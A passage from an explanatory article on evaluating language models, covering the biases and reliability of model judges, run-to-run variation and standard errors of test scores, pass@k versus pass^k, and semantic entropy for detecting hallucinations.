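| Label above the human one | 45–67% | 19–45% |
| Label below the human one | 5–12% | 2–11% |
| Cohen's kappa with people | 0.09–0.24 | 0.16–0.42 |

These percentages cover all the passages, relevant or not. The models rarely gave a non-relevant passage the top grade, but they often gave it a 1 or a 2.

Yu and colleagues suggest that models may be better suited to binary judgments. But four grades also give a model more ways to be slightly too generous, such as giving a 3 instead of a 2. When the researchers merged the grades, counting 0 and 1 as non-relevant and 2 and 3 as relevant, overrating was less common than when they asked for a binary label directly. This suggests that asking for grades and merging them later works better. A grade for "related" may help because the judge can use it for passages that are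 on topic but don't answer the query.

The researchers also tested what makes a passage look relevant, by adding one sentence to the start of passages that both the people and the models had labelled non-relevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version added the query itself. Gemma gave most of these passages the top grade, while Mistral and Qwen were less affected. Another version added a sentence that answered the query without using its words, by describing "orange cyprinids" that keep getting bigger. Most of the models gave these passages only a 1 or a 2. A response that repeats the user's question but doesn't answer it might therefore get too high a rating.

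All four models are far smaller than the judges most testers would now choose, so the percentages may not apply to stronger models. Testers can easily repeat the experiment with any judge, since it needs only irrelevant responses with the question pasted in front.

### Separating relevance from the judge's noise

If a judge rates a response 4 under one prompt and 3 after someone fixes a typo in the prompt, the change reflects the judge rather than the response. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) separate the judge's effect on ratings from the quality of the response, using a model from educational testing. In that model, a student's exam marks depend on both the student's hidden ability and the properties of each question. Here the response takes the place of the student, and each wording of the judge's prompt that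 of a question.

The model works in three steps:

1. Each response has a hidden quality θ, which is the same for every wording of the prompt.
2. Under a given wording, the judge forms an impression of θ plus random noise. The noise is smaller for wordings with a larger value of α, called the discrimination.
3. The judge turns the impression into a rating by comparing it with a series of thresholds. Let βₖ be the threshold for a rating of k or higher.

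The noise follows a logistic distribution, which is close to a normal one, so

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Suppose a response has θ = 0.5, and the thresholds for a 4 and a 5 are 0 and 1. If α is 2, the chance of at least a 4 is 73% and the chance of a 5 is 27%, so the chance of exactly a 4 is 46%. If a clumsier wording lowers α to 0.5, the chance of exactly a 4 falls to 12%, and the response is equally likely to get a 5 or a score below 4.

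This resembles the ordinal regression in the previous section, but the noise and the thresholds can change with the wording. To estimate them, Choi and colleagues gave each judge an original prompt and three altered versions, with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. Before making any comparison with people, they checked whether the range of hidden quality within each rating stayed similar across the four wordings, with a coefficient of variation below 0.10. They also checked whether at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflected real differences between responses rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

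For the relevance of news summaries, all seven judges passed the second check, but only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B passed the first. The values for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick were 0.25 and 0.36, so trivial edits to the prompt noticeably changed what their ratings meant. The original prompt, as printed in the paper, is also inconsistent, with a scale of 1 to 3 in the instructions and 1 to 5 in the output format.

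In separate tests on dialogue responses, more detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to wording. Adding reasoning helped some judges further but made GPT-4o-mini less consistent. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one improved the second measure, but a seven-point scale did not consistently improve it further.

The name "hidden quality" is a little misleading, because θ is whatever a judge's ratings have in common across the wordings. If a judge always prefers long responses, they will get a higher θ. Choi and colleagues therefore compare the estimates with human ratings in a second phase, and acknowledge that the model doesn't isolate biases towards length, position or the judge's own output.

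### Length, formatting and position

Soumik tested five judges for length bias with pairs of responses in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Other pairs presented the same content once as plain prose and once with formatting such as headings and bullet points. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other version.

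| Judge | Longer version | Formatted version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Formatting might make a response easier to read, but two people who judged 30 of the formatted pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average. Every language model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

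Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on ordinary MT-Bench pairs was always below 0.011. In ordinary pairs, however, the longer response may also be better or worse in other ways, which can hide the effect of length. Soumik's pairs are artificial, but they are a better test of whether padding makes a judge more likely to prefer a response.

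Position bias affects judges that compare two responses. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first response half the time. The deviation from half ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen chose the response in one position about 69% of the time. Newer models were not always less biased. For example, GPT-5.4 had a deviation of 0.083 with its built-in reasoning turned off. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, because it made the same mistakes each time.

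Rating one response at a time avoids position bias. When a model compares two responses, the usual remedy is to ask it twice, swapping their order the second time, and count a tie if the verdicts conflict.

### Favouring its own answers

Judges may also favour responses they wrote themselves. This bias is hard to measure, because a good model may prefer its own responses when they really are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by comparing responses that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10.

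LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response over an equally good one, in both orders, 74% of the time. In similar pairs, it chose a response picked in advance from another model only 43% of the time, so its self-preference was 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a self-preference of −0.23, which means it was biased against its own responses. Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses and three were close to neutral. Some of these preferences may reflect real differences in quality, because the scores from GPT-5 and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.66.

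Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference without writing style as a factor. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200, then rated all the selections on seven-point scales. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also put them near the top. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the researchers found no overall self-preference.

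Judges rated selections higher when told that the selections were their own. They gave their own selections an average of 4.92 when the prompt called them "your own selection" and 4.50 when it attributed them to "another language model". The gap was almost the same when the selections really came from another model, and all ten judges gave higher ratings under the first label. Testers should therefore hide where each response came from. That may not be enough for ordinary responses, since a judge might recognize its own style, which this experiment couldn't test.

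### The case for model judges

One argument for using models as judges is that they cost less than human raters. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 responses. They estimate that three human raters per response, at $25 an hour, would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments in five weeks, which would be impractical with human raters.

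Defenders also argue that people are an imperfect standard. Yang and colleagues cite MT-Bench figures in which people agreed with each other 81–82% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with them 80–85% of the time. In search evaluation, Yu and colleagues cite work in which model labels could replace human ones for comparing whole search systems. This is compatible with their own finding that model labels are inflated, because inflation that affects every system equally doesn't change the ranking.

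Agreement percentages make judges look somewhat better than they are. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But at the one-in-three chance level they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, since their agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie and their kappa apparently includes them. If so, judges are fairly good at picking the better response when people see a difference, but bad at recognizing ties.

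A model's results on one task also do little to predict its results on another. On JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but one of the lowest on JudgeBench.

### Checking a judge against people

A tester who wants to use a model judge for relevance therefore needs human ratings of their own kind of prompt and response. A reasonable check would be:

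1. Take a few hundred responses from the models under test, and have at least three people rate them with the judge's rubric, without knowing which model wrote which response.
2. Measure how well the people agree with each other, using ordinal alpha or weighted kappa. If they barely agree, fix the rubric first.
3. Have the judge rate the same responses, and measure its agreement with each person in the same way.
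4. Calculate the judge's average rating minus the people's average rating, separately for each model and for short and long responses.
5. Repeat the judge's ratings with small changes to the prompt.

The judge is a fair substitute for human raters if it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other, its average error is similar for every model being evaluated, and changes in wording don't alter the conclusion.

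The fourth step is easy to skip, but a judge whose errors differ between models can rank the wrong model first, as in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen. Equal errors can also lead to wrong decisions. Suppose people give two models averages of 3.8 and 3.6, and the judge overrates both by 0.5. The ranking is still right, but both models would wrongly pass a rule such as "release the model if its average is at least 4".

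The check also has to be repeated from time to time. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes change the model behind a service without announcing it, so a judge that passed in March may be a different model by June.

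## Measuring variation between repeated runs

Even with a well-checked grader, a test score can change because the model gives different responses each time. Suppose someone asks, "My train leaves at 9:50 and arrives at 13:15. How long is the journey?" and five runs give these replies:

1. "3 hours 25 minutes."
2. "3 hours 25 minutes."
3. "205 minutes."
4. "3 hours 35 minutes."
5. "4 hours 25 minutes."

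The top three are right and the other two are wrong. Whether this counts as consistent depends on what the tester compares.

### Four things called consistency

Five runs make ten pairs, so one simple measure is the share of pairs that match.

| What should stay the same | Measure | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Share of pairs with identical text | 1 of 10 |
| The final answer | Share of pairs with the same answer, ignoring wording and units | 3 of 10 |
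| The score | Share of pairs with the same score, or the variance of the scores | 4 of 10 |
| The answer after rewording | Share of pairs of differently worded prompts that get the same answer | Needs more prompts |

The scores match more often than the answers because the two wrong answers are different but both score zero. Requiring identical text makes sense for an engineer whose software compares outputs character by character, but it is too strict for most other purposes. A traveller only needs the final answer to stay the same, and a tester checking the precision of a benchmark result needs to know how much the scores vary. Run-to-run variation is what remains when the prompt and settings are fixed, so rewording the prompt tests something else.

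None of these measures shows whether the answer is right.

Some researchers instead report the share of pairs of runs that differ. Ayyagari (2026) calls this the flip rate in *Pinned and Still Unstable* and uses it for the verdicts of model judges. If a judge prefers one response in nine of ten runs and the other in the tenth, 9 of the 45 pairs differ, so the flip rate is 20%.

### Why repeated runs differ

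Setting the temperature to zero removes the most obvious cause of variation between runs, the random sampling of tokens, but some variation remains. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that this setting cut the judges' flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions.

Some providers no longer let testers choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default.

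Much of the variation at temperature zero comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model does a huge number of these additions for every token.

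A server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the order of the arithmetic depends on the size of the batch. That size changes with the load on the server, so the same prompt ends up in batches of different sizes. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), argue that this is the main reason for the variation.

Rounding usually makes no visible difference, because the most likely token is much more probable than the others. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can switch which one is more probable, and all the later text then builds on a different word. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities over repeated runs of four models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. Long responses are probably less repeatable because they contain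 more tokens that could change.

People who run a model on their own hardware can remove this variation by fixing the order of the arithmetic, but this makes the model slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for the original method from Thinking Machines Lab. SGLang also accepts a random seed for each request, so runs can be repeatable at temperatures above zero.

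A provider can also change the model. A 2025 list from Anthropic gives dated names, such as claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, and aliases, such as claude-3-5-sonnet-latest. An alias can switch to a newer model without any change in the tester's code. Unlike sampling, which affects each run separately, a change of model affects all the runs after it, so running a test ten times in one afternoon won't reveal it. Testers can use dated names where they exist, record the date of every run and occasionally repeat a few old prompts.

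### The grader's share of the variation

The grader may also give different verdicts on the same response. To measure this, Ayyagari saved the responses of ten models and had four judges assess them ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, the flip rate was 0.13% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 4.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates may be underestimates, because the platform could have returned some stored verdicts instead of running the judge again.

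Gemini's judgments changed mostly on close calls. Where its judgment changed at all, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed, which corresponds to a split of roughly 8–2 or 7–3 across the ten runs. These changes mostly cancelled out over the whole benchmark, and the same models made up the top three and the top five in every run. The two Claude Sonnet judges were less stable, and each judge's top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between its runs.

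Saved responses also make it possible to separate the grader's variation from the model's:

1. Grade each saved response several times. Any variation must come from the grader.
2. Generate several new responses to each prompt and grade each of them once. This variation comes from both the model and the grader.
3. Subtract the first variance from the second. What remains is the model's.

Suppose a judge rates relevance from 1 to 5. Repeated ratings of the same response have an average variance of 0.10, and ratings of new responses to the same prompt have an average variance of 0.30. The model then accounts for the remaining 0.20. If the judge's share were larger, it would make sense to rate each response a few times and average the ratings.

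Grading by code usually makes the first variance zero, but not always. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written programs on the coding site LeetCode, where about 7% of the runs failed by exceeding a time limit. Running time can vary a little, so the same program might pass on one submission and fail on the next.

Repeating one judge can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time, so a tester also needs to know how much the score depends on the choice of judge. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench ten times each, and had the same five models score every answer from 1 to 10. They split the variance of the scores into four parts, shown here for the weakest and one of the strongest models:

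| Source of variance | Qwen 2.5 7B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 1.530 | 0.393 |
| Repeated answers to the same question | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| How generous the judge is | 0.947 | 0.427 |
| Everything else | 1.486 | 0.830 |

Claude's scores barely changed when it answered the same question again, though the text may have varied in ways that didn't affect the judges' scores. The last row includes both the judges' own run-to-run variation and their disagreements about particular answers. Each judge scored each answer only once, so the study can't separate the two.

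Differences in how high judges tend to score matter more than their size in the table suggests. Averaging over 80 questions reduces the other sources of variation to a small fraction of their original size, but not this one, because a judge that scores high does so on every question. For a final MT-Bench score based on one judge and one answer per question, Zhu and colleagues attribute more than 94% of the variance to the choice of judge. Three different models ranked first depending on which of the five judges was used.

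Error bars that ignore this can therefore be far too narrow. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary 95% intervals become less likely to contain the true value as data grows, because they shrink around a number that the judge or the prompt has shifted. Zhu and colleagues suggest rotating several judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers, which costs no more than using one judge. Taking the average of all five judges as correct, they found that with five judgments per question, a single judge put the wrong model first 51% of the time, compared with 20% for the rotation.

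### The standard error of a test score

Now suppose the grader is reliable, and a tester gives a model n questions and runs each one K times. The score is the average over all the responses. Its precision depends on two variances:

- V_between is how much the model's long-run average differs from question to question, because some questions are harder than others.
- V_within is how much its score on a single question varies from run to run, averaged over the questions.

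The variance of the score follows in three steps:

1. For one question, the average of K independent runs differs from the long-run average by a random error with variance V_within / K.
2. The question is itself a random choice from all the questions the tester could have asked, which adds V_between. The total for one question is V_between + V_within / K.
3. Averaging over n independently chosen questions divides this by n.

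So

variance of the score = (V_between + V_within / K) / n

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an equivalent derivation and recommends reporting the standard error next to every score.

For example, a model with 80% accuracy could have V_between = 0.11 and V_within = 0.05. If answers are scored as right or wrong, the two add up to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, which here is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

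| Questions | Runs of each | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.028 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.024 |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.023 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.013 |

Running every question five times instead of once narrows the confidence interval only from about ±5.5 percentage points to ±4.8, because extra runs reduce only the uncertainty from variation between runs of the same question (V_within). Doubling the number of questions narrows the interval more, with fewer than half as many responses, because it also reduces the uncertainty from differences between questions.

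The tester needs at least two runs to estimate the two variances. If the model answers a question correctly in a share q of K runs, the within-question variance is q(1 − q) × K / (K − 1). For four right answers in five runs, this is 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.20. V_within is the average of this variance over all the questions. V_between is the variance of the questions' average scores minus V_within / K.

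Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that the spread of total scores across repeated runs is a poor estimate even of the run-to-run variance. In a simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times larger than for one that used the results on each question. The spread of the totals also leaves out V_between. In the example above, the totals would typically vary by about 1.6 points, but the standard error for a single run is 2.8.

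Another mistake is to treat 1,000 responses to 200 questions as 1,000 independent results, which gives a standard error of 0.013 instead of 0.024. A similar problem arises when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error on one reading test.

V_between doesn't matter when the test contains every question of interest, such as the complete list of questions for a driving theory exam, because the only uncertainty then comes from the runs. The variance is V_within / (nK), and the standard error for five runs of 200 questions falls to 0.007. Most testers want to know how a model would do on other questions of the same kind, so they need the full formula.

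### Why a lower temperature doesn't help

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce V_within, unless the tester wants to study the model at that lower temperature. Suppose the probability of the right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At the normal temperature, V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if the probability was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. V_within falls to zero, but V_between rises to 1/4, so the total is the same and more runs can no longer reduce it.

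Setting the temperature to zero may also change the average score. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model's probability of giving the right one varies evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions. The average score would be 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. When the answer is a single token and the provider reveals the probabilities, it is better to use the probability of the right token as the score. This removes the sampling noise without changing what the test measures.

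### How much repetition gains in practice

Zhou and colleagues measured both variances for 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode problems. They used two prompts and ran each problem five times with each, for a total of 15,840 graded programs. The most that unlimited repetition can do is to divide the variance of a score by

1 + V_within / V_between

For the invented model above, this value is 1.45, so unlimited runs would make the confidence interval 17% narrower. Among the 14 models with consistent settings, the median was 1.34 and the highest was 1.71, so unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by 14% and 23% respectively.

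The gain was small because, on average, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and acknowledge that the gain could be larger at higher temperatures or on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

Good new questions may be expensive to write, which is an argument for more runs. If a question costs c_q and a response costs c_r, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs for a fixed budget is

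K = √(V_within × c_q / (V_between × c_r))

For the invented model, about three runs is best if a question costs 20 times as much as a response. They recommend starting with two or three runs in any case, because a single run can't show how large the two variances are.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Testers often care less about a model's exact score than about whether it beats another model. If both answer the same questions, the tester can run a paired comparison, which means subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the average and standard error of those differences. An unusually hard question lowers both scores, so it has little effect on the difference.

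Let V_diff be the variance, from question to question, of the difference between the two models' long-run averages. Then

variance of the difference = (V_diff + (V_within of one model + V_within of the other) / K) / n

Suppose two models both have the variances from the earlier example, and their long-run averages on each question have a correlation of 0.8. V_diff is then 2 × 0.11 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.044. With 200 questions, these are the smallest differences that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level:

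| | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each model | 7.8 points | 6.8 points |
| Same questions, paired | 5.3 points | 3.5 points |

Pairing requires no extra data if the models have already answered the same questions. It also makes repeated runs more useful, because it removes much of the variation between questions but not the variation between runs. Five runs reduce the standard error by a third in the paired comparison but by only 13% in the unpaired one.

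Wang found the same pattern in real results. In paired comparisons of models on many benchmarks, the noise from repeated runs was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Either one alone reduced it only to 8.

This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues, who calculated how much repetition improves a single model's score, where the difficulty of the questions matters more. Temperature also affects the result. On one coding benchmark, Wang found that the choice of questions contributed more noise than repeated runs at a temperature of 0.2, but less at 0.8.

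Khoeurn and colleagues made a paired comparison of their question-answering system with a simpler one, using 100 questions about Korean policy reports and three runs of each system. On a scale from 0 to 2, their system scored 0.226 points higher on completeness (95% interval 0.115 to 0.344) and 0.060 higher on correctness (95% interval −0.080 to 0.200). With a different underlying model, it scored 0.118 lower on correctness. The results therefore support the claim that their system's answers are more complete, but not that they are more correct.

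### How often a single run gets the order wrong

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran every configuration 30 times. It compared 12 models, and ten strategies for using one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. In some strategies the model answers directly, while in others it searches through many partial solutions. The six tasks included programming, science problems and writing sonnets.

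On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the best strategy beat the next best in only 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model beat the next best in 88%. A tester who ran each strategy once would therefore fail to rank the better one first almost a quarter of the time.

The researchers then tried to reduce the variation. Clearer prompts and better software for extracting answers raised the scores but didn't make them more stable. Increasing the reasoning effort cost more without reliably improving the scores or their stability. In a number puzzle called Game of 24, replacing the model's own assessment of partial solutions with a perfect one improved both.

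Lowering the temperature to zero didn't help either, although it had made the judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* much more stable. The results may differ because a judge gives one verdict, while many of these strategies call the model repeatedly, so a small change in an early step can affect everything after it. Some of the strategies also include random steps. A model judge graded one of the six tasks, so part of the variation there may have come from the judge.

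Run-to-run variation can be even larger on a test with few problems and a sensitive scoring system. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran five models three times each on the same eight programming contests from the website Codeforces. They calculated each model's Elo rating, a measure of skill originally from chess, from where it would have placed among the human contestants.

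| Model | Average ratings over three runs |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 1832, 1503 and 1483 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | From 1365 to 1580 |
| Kimi K2 | From 1919 to 1948 |

MiniMax-M2's rating varied by up to 349 points between runs, although the model and the contests were the same. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with a 349-point advantage should win about 88% of the time. The first run alone would have made the model look much stronger than either of the others.

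The scoring system magnifies small differences. In one of the hardest contests, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its rating for that contest differed by 1,348 points, while an accuracy score would have changed by only one problem. MiniMax-M2 varied the most of the five models, so its range isn't typical. Three runs are also too few to estimate precisely how much any of these ratings vary.

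### Two systems with the same average

Even a precise average doesn't show whether a system is dependable. Suppose two systems both have an accuracy of 80%. One has an 80% chance of getting any question right on each run, while the other gets the same 80% of the questions right on every run.

If a tester runs each question five times, the patchy system will get all five right on about 33% of the questions (0.8⁵), and the steady system will on 80%. In the variance formula, all of the patchy system's variance is within questions, and all of the steady system's is between them.

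Two metrics make this difference visible. For a question that a system gets right with probability p:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, p^k.

The tester calculates the metric for each question and then averages over the questions.

| | Patchy | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
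| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |

The order of these calculations matters because raising the steady system's overall accuracy to the fifth power would give 33%, while its true pass^5 is 80%.

In practice, p is unknown, so the tester estimates the metrics from repeated runs. If a system succeeds in 8 runs out of 10, the 10 runs form 45 possible pairs. Both runs succeed in 28 of these pairs and at least one succeeds in 44, so pass^2 is about 62% and pass@2 is about 98%. The same method works for any k up to the number of runs.

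Pass@k is appropriate when something can reliably pick out a success. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can generate ten programs and keep one that passes, and nine failures waste only some time and computing. Pass@k also suits mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Without such a check, it can be very misleading. A system with a 10% chance of success has a pass@20 of 88%, but a user who can't tell which answers are right has only a 10% chance of choosing a correct one.

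Pass^k is appropriate when every attempt must succeed. An assistant that processes refunds, for example, has to apply the policy correctly for every customer. Pass^k also suits the refusal of harmful requests, where one failure in many attempts may be enough to cause harm. The value of k should reflect how often people will rely on the system, because pass^k falls as k rises unless the system either always succeeds or always fails on each question. A system with a 99% chance of success on every question has a pass^10 of 90% but a pass^100 of only 37%.

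With k = 1, both metrics equal ordinary accuracy, which is enough when users ask each question once and one failure does about as much harm as another. The gap between pass@k and pass^k shows how much a system's performance depends on chance. In the LeetCode results, the models solved an average of 20.3% of the problems in some runs but not others, so their pass@5 would have been about 20 percentage points higher than their pass^5.

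## Whether consistent answers are correct answers

A system that gives the same answer in every run may be wrong in every run. Even so, people often take agreement as a sign of truth, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so:

1. A model that lacks a fact guesses.
2. Guesses are arbitrary, so they scatter over repeated runs.
3. A model that has the fact gives it every time.
4. So scattered answers reveal ignorance, and matching answers reveal knowledge.

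Kalai and colleagues asked a chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates, which fits this argument. Because the dates differed, even a user who didn't know the right one could tell that at least two were wrong.

The premises don't always hold. A model that lacks a fact may abstain, and five replies of "I don't know" are perfectly consistent but show no knowledge of the fact. A question may also have several right answers, so a model that knows them all can give a different one each time.

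The second premise causes the most trouble. Guesses vary between runs when nothing favours one answer over another, as with the birthday of a little-known person. But a model could repeat the same wrong answer in every run if it learned a popular myth from its training text, such as the claim that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye.

When a question has only one right answer, disagreement among a model's answers proves that some of them are wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

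### Semantic entropy

Comparing the exact text of answers would overstate disagreement, because "September 10" and "He was born on 10 September" give the same date. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure disagreement in meaning instead. Entropy is a number that grows as a set of probabilities becomes more spread out. Their method has three steps:

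1. Sample several answers to one question. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go together if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model judges this.
3. Let p be the share of answers in a group, and add up over the groups:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

This simpler version only counts answers. The main version weights them by their token probabilities, and the two performed about equally well.

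Suppose five answers about a birthday are split 2-2-1 among September 10, March 3 and June 21.

| Grouping of five answers | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 ln 1 | 0 |
| 4-1 | −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 2-2-1 | −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.2 ln 0.2 | 1.05 |
| 1-1-1-1-1 | −5 × 0.2 ln 0.2 | 1.61 |

The true date doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation, so five identical wrong answers also score 0.

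The grouping step can also go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely error.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. They say it doesn't address errors a model makes consistently, such as common misconceptions.

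### How well disagreement detects errors

Researchers usually score these methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. In the original 2024 tests, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, while three rival methods scored 0.69 to 0.70. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are long out of date.

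Several 2026 studies used newer models. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) and *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) both tested semantic entropy on small open models. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) compared many methods on two GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on long answers from five models.

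| Study | Task | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Semantic entropy | 0.75–0.88 |
| *Semantic Self-Distillation* | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Semantic entropy | 0.79–0.85 |
| *Semantic Self-Distillation* | Multiple choice (MMLU) | Semantic entropy | 0.61–0.71 |
| Chauhan and colleagues | Trivia (SimpleQA) | Best method using only text | 0.78–0.85 |
| Chauhan and colleagues | Reading comprehension (DROP) | Best method using only text | 0.64–0.72 |
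| Bouchard and colleagues | Claims in long answers | Best method | 0.67–0.80 |
| Bouchard and colleagues | Claims in long answers | Asking a question about each claim | 0.56–0.65 |

The text-only methods in Chauhan and colleagues' study include asking the model how confident it is, so those figures don't measure agreement alone.

Disagreement between runs detects wrong answers best on trivia questions. It may do worse on multiple-choice questions partly because there are few wrong answers to choose from. With four options, two random guesses match a quarter of the time.

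One of the best methods for long answers was also one of the simplest. It splits the response into claims, samples ten more responses to the same prompt, and checks how many of them support each claim. When Bouchard and colleagues used this method to remove the least-supported half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of accurate claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

The weakest method in the table follows the long-answer version of semantic entropy, which turns each claim into a question and asks the model that question several times. Bouchard and colleagues explain that this often fails with very small claims because the model can give different answers that are all correct. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" might become "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer and presenter.

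Too few samples also weaken the signal. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) found that a related method did substantially worse with three responses than with ten, and that using more than ten added little.

A good AUROC doesn't mean that the most consistent answers are safe to trust. Phillips and colleagues found that many wrong answers had an entropy of zero, as did many right answers, so no entropy cutoff can separate them. For one model, Ministral 8B, they chose a cutoff meant to keep the error rate among accepted biomedical answers below a strict limit, but on new questions the error rate was well above that limit.

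### Errors that every run repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong temperature-zero answer whose meaning is repeated in all 15 sampled answers. Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that trend continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

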